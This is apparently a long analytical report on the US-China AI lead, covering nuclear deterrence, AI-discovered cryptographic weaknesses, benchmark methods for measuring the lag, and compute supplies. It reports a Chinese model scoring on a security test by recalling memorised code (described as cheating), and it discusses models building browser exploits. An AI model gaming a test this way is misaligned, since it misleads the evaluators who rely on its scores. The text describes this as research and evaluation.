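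Washington was also unwilling to exploit its nuclear monopoly. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted, but Truman's government never adopted the idea. Bostrom discusses this episode and suggests that an AI pursuing its own goals might lack the scruples and caution that held people back. That may be right, but it doesn't help much in predicting what an American president would do with an AI lead over China.

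The American nuclear monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from attacking Western Europe, but he may never have intended to attack, and historians can't know what he would have done if the United States hadn't had the bomb.

People who expect more from an AI lead can point out that software is easier to copy than plutonium is to produce. A lab that trains a better hacking model can run thousands of copies the same day on chips it already owns, so in cyber operations the leader wouldn't need years to build up a stockpile. A better drone design would take longer to put to use, because someone still has to build the drones.

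The monopoly also ended sooner than the Americans expected. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one a few weeks later, almost four years before that date. Spies had helped them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed on so much information that the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The error matters because a government that plans to exploit a lead has to know roughly how long it will last.

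The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, yet it could not impose its will on the Soviet Union. A seven-month lead in AI looks like a weak basis for doing so with China, because the lead would have to work much faster and against an opponent that already has nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear retaliation

China had about 600 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and Russia has thousands. Both keep some on submarines and mobile launchers so that they could retaliate even after a surprise attack. As long as they can retaliate, no lead in AI will let the United States dictate terms on anything either country considers worth a nuclear war.

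An AI-equipped attacker would have to find nearly every weapon. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each one. It would also have to rely on a system that nobody had ever tried in a real war.

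Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Sensors could locate the quietest submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could disable weapons before launch. In a January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei was not confident that nuclear deterrence would hold, because AI might find ways to track submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that give warning of a launch.

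Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more sceptical in a Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). They examined whether AI could help a country find an enemy's weapons, cripple its command system or shoot down its missiles, and judged the practical obstacles very great in each case. The defender can also respond, for instance by building more launchers and decoys. Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argued in a 2025 paper on future warfare that AI would help forces hide from and deceive their enemies as well as find them.

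Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger argument for now. A defender needs only a few surviving weapons, and sea water blocks most signals, however good the software that analyses them. But Amodei's examples expose a flaw in the calculation about launchers, which assumes that each one must be dealt with separately. A successful attack on the command system could stop all of them at once. This is the most likely way for an AI lead to weaken deterrence, because it depends on hacking, where AI has improved most. A rival that feared such an attack might try to sabotage the leader's AI projects first, as Schmidt and two co-authors argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

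Even secure nuclear weapons protect a country only from the most serious attacks. They have never stopped spying, for instance, because no government would start a nuclear war over a rival reading its diplomats' messages. A country without nuclear weapons lacks even that protection, so an AI lead could give the United States a decisive advantage over a non-nuclear state without giving it one over China.

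### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

An AI lead has had its clearest test so far in spying. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. Anyone who finds a shortcut may be able to read other people's messages or forge their signatures.

The first signs came in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on two algorithms. One attack seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Neither attack affected any system in operation.

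On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, a newer family of methods that uses different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers.

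The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the British had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms, and he told journalists to ask the NSA who had found the weakness. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell to a two-year low.

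The Financial Times identified the companies that same day, and they confirmed it on 5 December. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software update can remove them from the algorithms. Both companies promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to make public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates, and have moved up their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

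Many people confused these discoveries with four papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum methods. The companies say the discoveries and the papers are unrelated. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the confusion arose partly because the experts who knew the details had apparently promised to keep them secret, so everyone else had to guess. Outsiders therefore can't tell how serious the weaknesses are. A weakness can be anything from a flaw that makes an attack modestly easier to a complete break, and Global Times reports that nobody has broken a widely used algorithm.

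#### What being first was worth

The United States gained a head start on defence. Its government could study the problem in private, plan a response with the companies before its rivals knew about the problem, and choose when to tell its allies. The timing was also lucky. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had written that there could hardly be a better moment for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the replacement methods were already on their way. Whitehouse says that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

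A lead of a few months is enough time to warn people about security weaknesses, but not to fix them all. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the middle of 2027 to repair their own systems, even though they are rich, technically expert and in a hurry. Britain's deadline for its most important systems is the end of 2030. If a Chinese lab found the same weaknesses seven months after American labs did, many systems would still be unprotected.

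The same discoveries could be even more useful for attack. No official has said that the United States is using them to spy, but officials wouldn't disclose it if it were. WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* reports that, according to the NSA, America's adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. American agencies could do the same. Upgrading a system does not protect messages copied before the upgrade, so a short lead could give a spy agency years of old secrets, even if the rival fixed its systems soon afterwards.

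It is hard to exploit a secret weakness fully while also defending against it. The weakness is most useful to spies while nobody else suspects it, but the owners of vulnerable systems won't hurry to replace them unless someone warns them. When Washington issued the warning, it also let Beijing know that there was a weakness to find.

#### How long it might last

Two companies separately found weaknesses, apparently within a few months. This suggests that the discoveries depended more on the general level of the models than on one team's brilliance. If so, other labs will probably make similar discoveries once their models are good enough. The US agencies seem to agree. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they expect such abilities to spread widely, including to criminals and America's adversaries.

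But the coincidence is limited evidence, because the companies haven't published dates or said whether they found the same weaknesses. The second discovery could have come a week after the first or several months after. Their near tie shows that neither could have kept the knowledge to itself for long, but because both are American companies with similar models and plenty of chips, it doesn't show that any Chinese lab has the knowledge too. Both companies also went to the same government, so the United States as a country was still first.

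The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Both companies appear to be carrying on. They argue that stopping would not prevent adversaries from finding the same things, because "American labs are not the only research labs". The NSA's reported request makes more sense if the Americans are well ahead, since each new discovery is then one more secret that a spy could steal.

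Chinese labs are working on similar problems, though not yet at the same level, as far as outsiders can tell. China is holding a competition to choose new encryption standards and published 119 proposals in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), researchers collected 556 security findings in two months of testing and credited Chinese models with helping to make 63 of them, 25 of which they rated critical. A model from Z.ai contributed to 56 of the 63. These flaws were in experimental designs, where they are usually easier to find than in algorithms that experts have attacked for decades. Chen, the Shanghai engineer, says that Chinese models still lag in finding bugs in mature, widely used software.

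The Chinese newspaper Global Times argues that if only a few foreign models can find the worst security flaws, foreigners in effect decide when China can start repairing its own systems. China can avoid part of this problem by adopting post-quantum encryption quickly, which doesn't require a frontier model. But it has not yet chosen its standards for that encryption, and the American ones are already in use.

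## How far ahead the United States is

The ratios in the previous section were based on a plausible American lead of seven months. Estimates published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to a year and a half. Politics explains some of this spread, but technical choices explain more, especially which tests an analyst uses and how the analyst converts a difference in scores into a length of time.

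### From test scores to months

CAISI has explained its method in the most detail. AI tests vary in difficulty, so averaging a model's raw percentages on different tests gives a number that is hard to interpret. CAISI gets round this with item response theory, a technique that exam designers use to compare students. Each AI model counts as a student and each task as an exam question. A model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the chance *p* that the model solves the task is

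*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI runs many models on many tasks and finds the values that best fit the results.

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, which in this formula is e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂) whatever the task. The formula therefore assumes that the better model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task, though real models are more uneven. CAISI still uses it because it is simple and predicts results well.

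CAISI then rescales θ so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds, as in chess ratings. One unit of θ is about 174 points, and a gap of *D* points multiplies the odds by 10^(*D*/400).

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and the DeepSeek model 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio could be from about 11 to 18. GPT-5.5 should have a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and a 61 per cent chance of solving one that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10 per cent of the time.

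To convert the gap in points into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It keeps only the models that beat every earlier model from the same country, and fits one straight line to the American models and another to the Chinese ones. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in ability on a given day, while the horizontal distance is the time since the American line was at the Chinese line's current level, which CAISI treats as the lag. In May 2026 the lag was about eight months. Comparing individual models gives a similar figure, since DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

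If scores rise in a straight line, the lag equals the gap in scores divided by the leader's rate of improvement. American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. If they had improved half as fast, the same gap would have counted as a lag of 17 months.

The lag also measures only how long Chinese companies took to catch up in the past. DeepSeek took eight and a half months to match GPT-5, but a Chinese company could take more or less time to match GPT-5.5, depending on how fast Chinese models improve from here.

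### Why percentages mislead

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in 2026. This was a gap of 39 points on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

Arena's points work like CAISI's, except that a model is matched against another model instead of a task. Voters only slightly preferred the American model, whose 39-point lead implies a chance of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 per cent, of winning a vote.

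The 2.7 per cent figure means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. The figure is a gap of 39 points divided by a score of about 1,450. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, each model would still win as many votes, but the figure would fall to 1.6 per cent. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to almost 9 per cent.

The 56 per cent win rate and CAISI's fourteenfold odds can both be right. Any good model can answer many of the questions people ask on Arena, and voters who can't check the answers to a difficult question may choose the one that reads better. CAISI's tasks have answers that a computer can mark, and several of its tests are hard enough to separate the leading models.

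Other percentages have the same weakness in a milder form. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October the state-run newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), gave a figure of about 3 per cent. Even where a score has a real zero, such as the share of questions answered correctly, a 6 per cent gap can represent a small or a large difference. A model that gets 47 questions right out of 100 is 6 per cent behind one that gets 50, and the two are nearly interchangeable. A model that gets 93 right is also 6 per cent behind one that gets 99, but it makes seven times as many mistakes.

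The gap on any fixed test also tends to close as the test ages, because the leader nears the maximum score. On the three mathematics tests in CAISI's May evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 to 97 per cent, so those tests could no longer measure how far apart the two models were.

### Evidence for a short or shrinking lead

DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months. The gap looked even smaller on the tests it chose to publish. CAISI noted that, by DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro performed about as well as two American models that were only two months old.

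A developer's estimate of its own product deserves some suspicion, but government testers have also found short lags. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with earlier closed-weight ones and put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026. The lag was six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025.

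The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole computer networks. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

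AISI also warned that its result might not last. It had matched GLM-5.2 with American models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought two of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. A developer that is four months behind after a small advance could take much longer to match a large one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is roughly the gap between China and the United States.

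The strongest evidence for near-parity came in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Code Arena: Frontend, a ranking based on people's votes on web pages that models have built. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported scores of 1,679 for Kimi K3 and 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. By Arena's formula, that 48-point gap gives Kimi K3 a win rate of about 57 per cent against Fable 5, so China's lead in web design was about as small as the American lead that Stanford had reported in general use.

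On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reported that Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before Kimi K3, and Fable 5 37 days before. The horizontal method therefore gives a lag of five to seven weeks on this index. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the result with earlier estimates of six to twelve months, which had reassured American officials and executives. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further and wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

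### Evidence for a firmer lead

Kimi K3 did much worse on harder tests. It solved about 39 per cent of the problems in the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems written for expert mathematicians. The Decoder described this score as far behind the leading models.

The gap was larger still in exploit development, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench tests this on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average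 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

A result on one skill could be a quirk of how Moonshot trained its model. Several organisations have measured DeepSeek V4 Pro on different tests, which gives a broader comparison. Their estimates put it two to eight months behind US models.

| Test | Closest American match | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
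| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 |
| Tests in five fields (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 |

The second row comes from yaroslavvb's web page *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which applies the horizontal method to the Artificial Analysis index.

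CAISI's figure deserves more weight than the two at the top because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of those tests use tasks that developers can't freely look up. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. On a public test of software repair, the gap was much smaller, at 81 to 74.

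*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. This is most likely because their developers tune them harder for the public tests, where good scores bring attention. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

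Memorisation inflates both American and Chinese models' scores on public material, though private tests suggest that it inflates the Chinese scores more. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on a test by the security company Irregular, in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 looked for planted flaws in code. Code recalled from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. The company had seen closed models do the same.

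In the longest record, also from Epoch, every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The lag was never shorter than four months and reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

#### Seven months or four?

Most of the apparent fall in the American lead between Epoch's two averages, from seven months to four in 2026, comes from a change in how Epoch defined catching up. In the older study, Epoch counted a Chinese model as having caught up with an American one if its score was no more than one point lower. In the newer study, Epoch counted it as having caught up unless the American model was better by a statistically significant margin, which is an easier standard to meet. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average rose from four months to six.

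The measured gap also depends on the day of the comparison. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its first day. Every day without a better Chinese model would add a day to the lag. A comparison made on the day of a Chinese release therefore measures the gap near its smallest, and the next American release can widen it again. Most news reports about China catching up appear on release days. Epoch avoids this problem by averaging the gap over every day of the period.

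### October to December 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No open-weight model had ranked so high before.

Five weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores on the same index of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had grown from 3 points to 18, partly because Anthropic had released a better model and partly because Artificial Analysis had changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do less well, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's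 Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at only 11 or 12 points in early December, perhaps because it compared Kimi with several leading models instead of the single best one.

Moonshot's own test results are more informative than either total. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, published the full list, and these are some of the larger contrasts:

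| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long software projects (SWE Marathon) | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Expert questions, with tools (HLE-Full) | 70.0 | 67.7 | 57.2 |
| Using a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| Expert questions, no tools (HLE-Diamond) | 39.4 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Program Bench | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| Exploit development (ExploitBench) | 74.7 | 91.0 | 100 |

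On these figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up in some kinds of coding and office work but was well behind in unaided expert knowledge and hacking. Interconnects AI, a newsletter whose author builds open models, argues that averages can hide this kind of unevenness. Moonshot selected the tests, so the results that show its model behind are more convincing than those that show it ahead.

Moonshot's models are improving quickly on ExploitBench, but so are the best American ones. In July the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent and Kimi K3 scored 32.2. Three months later Kimi K3.1 Pro had nearly reached the American average from July, if Moonshot ran the test in a comparable way. By then GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, so the test can no longer measure how far ahead that model is.

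People who used Kimi K3.1 Pro for real work were less impressed than its score on the Artificial Analysis index would suggest. Agent Arena ranks models on long tasks that users give them, counting complaints, corrections and failed commands. Over more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall.

#### Four verdicts on GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, is the Chinese model whose hacking ability outsiders have examined most closely. Their results disagree.

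Anthropic found the Chinese model GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, a model only four months older. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Irregular ran 13 realistic attacks with several stages each, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. Irregular first saw this pattern of progress in GPT-5.2, which was eight months older. Epoch combined several cyber tests and estimated that open-weight models lag by six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

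The Israeli company A Security found no lag. It built new web applications with planted flaws, which no model could have seen in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, while five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did no better than GLM-5.3. This is a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models do well only on familiar tests. But the American side included no model from Anthropic, and one of the five was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model in Google's range. A Security also gave every model the same list of leads to follow, so the test didn't measure how well the models decide where to look.

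Anthropic's figure is the most alarming, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the dangers of free Chinese rivals. But the figure also shows that a competitor had nearly matched Anthropic's own product, which doesn't obviously help its sales. Epoch's six to seven months is the best single estimate because it doesn't depend on one test. It also agrees with Epoch's separate finding in September of a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

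By the end of the year, most summaries of the evidence put the lag close to this figure. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put it at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put it at six to seven months, though both rely partly on Epoch's work. Tom's Hardware suggested that tighter American rules on chips and distillation could extend the lag to nine months, but no test has yet shown this happening.

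### What the numbers leave out

All of these comparisons use models that the public or outside testers can use. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make it eight or nine months. The two months are a personal estimate, but counting unreleased models surely does lengthen the lead. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses that they had found with unreleased models. Whether to count such models depends on the question, because they can help their makers' researchers and perhaps the government, but not a hospital or a factory.

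Chinese models are usually much cheaper than the best American models, but their price advantage over American models of similar ability is much smaller. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Bloomberg Businessweek* had seven models build the same website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of them got everything working. The job cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and only $4.35 with GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five tests out of seven, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

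Average scores also don't show how often a model completes a whole job. Kimi K3 completed AISI's network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. If those rates are right, a hacker who wanted a 95 per cent chance of at least one success would need 29 attempts with Kimi K3 and about three with the American models. To be equally good value, Kimi K3 would have to cost roughly a tenth as much per attempt; in the coffee-shop test it cost about a quarter as much as Fable 5. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rates precisely, but the difference is large. It matters less to a criminal who can keep trying than to a company that needs the job done properly the first time.

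Finally, a lag of the same number of months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was six months behind and added that "the months are denser now". Epoch's index also shows faster progress. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, a gain of about 1.1 points a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, which is a gain of about 2.2 points a month since April. If China stayed seven months behind, its gap on the index would grow from about 8 points at the earlier pace to about 16 at the later one.

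### Officials' and executives' estimates

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. His estimate fits the test results well, especially after allowing for unreleased models. Trump's own estimate of a year to a year and a half is too high to fit them, since even a year is at least five months more than the public estimates. He may have had classified information about what American laboratories hold back, but it would have to account for that difference.

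Executives have generally described a smaller lead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind". Huang was not offering a measurement, and he wanted permission to sell more chips to China. A narrow lead supports his argument that restrictions have failed, and American AI developers can also use it to argue against regulation.

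The American lead belongs to a handful of companies, although these statements also attribute it to the whole country. EconoTimes reports that Amazon's Ergo model took 177 days to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By that measure, Amazon, one of the richest companies in America, was almost six months behind Anthropic, about as far behind as China is said to be. The American lead would be much smaller if two or three of the leading companies fell behind.

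### Is a lead of months a tie?

The Brookings view that a lead of months is a dead heat fits only some of these tests. For the coffee-shop website, the gap was negligible and the cheaper model was the better choice. But in July 2026, the American models could build attacks on a browser, which Kimi K3 could not do at all.

Brookings also argues that how fast the gap is changing matters more than its size. China narrowed the gap quickly for a while but has not gained steadily since early 2025. Epoch measured a gap of 14 months in May 2024, and by January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 was about four months behind OpenAI's preview of o1. At that rate the gap would have disappeared by the middle of 2025, but instead it has moved up and down. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 six months behind in June. Kimi K3 then came within weeks on one index, and the estimates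 at the end of the year were back at six or seven months. China has kept pace even though progress in the United States has sped up.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while people in Washington keep saying that China is catching up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she describes asking people there how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She argues that the worry is partly psychological, and that critics point to China's electricity or its supply of engineers when the test scores don't support their case.

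A country can be right to worry about a rival that is seven months behind. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by analyzing security fixes that had not yet reached users. Better American models existed by then, but Firefox users were still exposed because GLM-5.3 was good enough to build the attacks and anyone could download it.

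## Computing power and chip export controls

Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind the best American models with a small fraction of the computing power that American developers have. Since 2022 the US government has tried to shrink that fraction by restricting sales of advanced chips. How much this helps depends on what AI companies use their chips for, and training the final version of a model is only one of those uses.

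### What the chips are for

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. Bigger models and more text usually give better results, but each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute the last one took.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that during training. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 H100s three months. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Other companies may need more computing power. Anthropic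 believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Even so, China has enough chips for dozens of runs of this size at once, so a shortage of chips can't by itself keep Chinese companies from training a very good model.

The shortage affects research more. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for developing AI, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from what works. American firms now use more than half of their compute for this and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

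Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *C* is the compute available for research. If two companies have the same research labour but one has ten times the compute, it progresses 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. The exponents are rough, but the model reflects how much researchers depend on compute to test their ideas.

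Once a model is on sale, every answer it gives also takes up chips. A company short of chips has to choose between serving customers and doing research, and turning customers away leaves it less money to buy more. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### The American and Chinese stocks

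By the end of 2025 the leading chip designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 per cent of that computing power, or over 14 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about 5 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, or roughly a million, and their share had been falling.

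Epoch left out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026, included both:

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
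| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and use, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement gives the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk says it is confident only of the order of magnitude.

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power depend on what is compared. Epoch's analysis of customs records implies a ratio of about seven to one between the United States and China, with 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compares the two countries' top laboratories and puts the ratio at 16 to one, even after including the compute that Chinese labs rent. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen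 models, said that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

Comparing laboratories is more useful here, because most AI chips aren't owned by frontier companies or used for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. China's chips are also spread among many companies.

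### Legal imports and the changing rules

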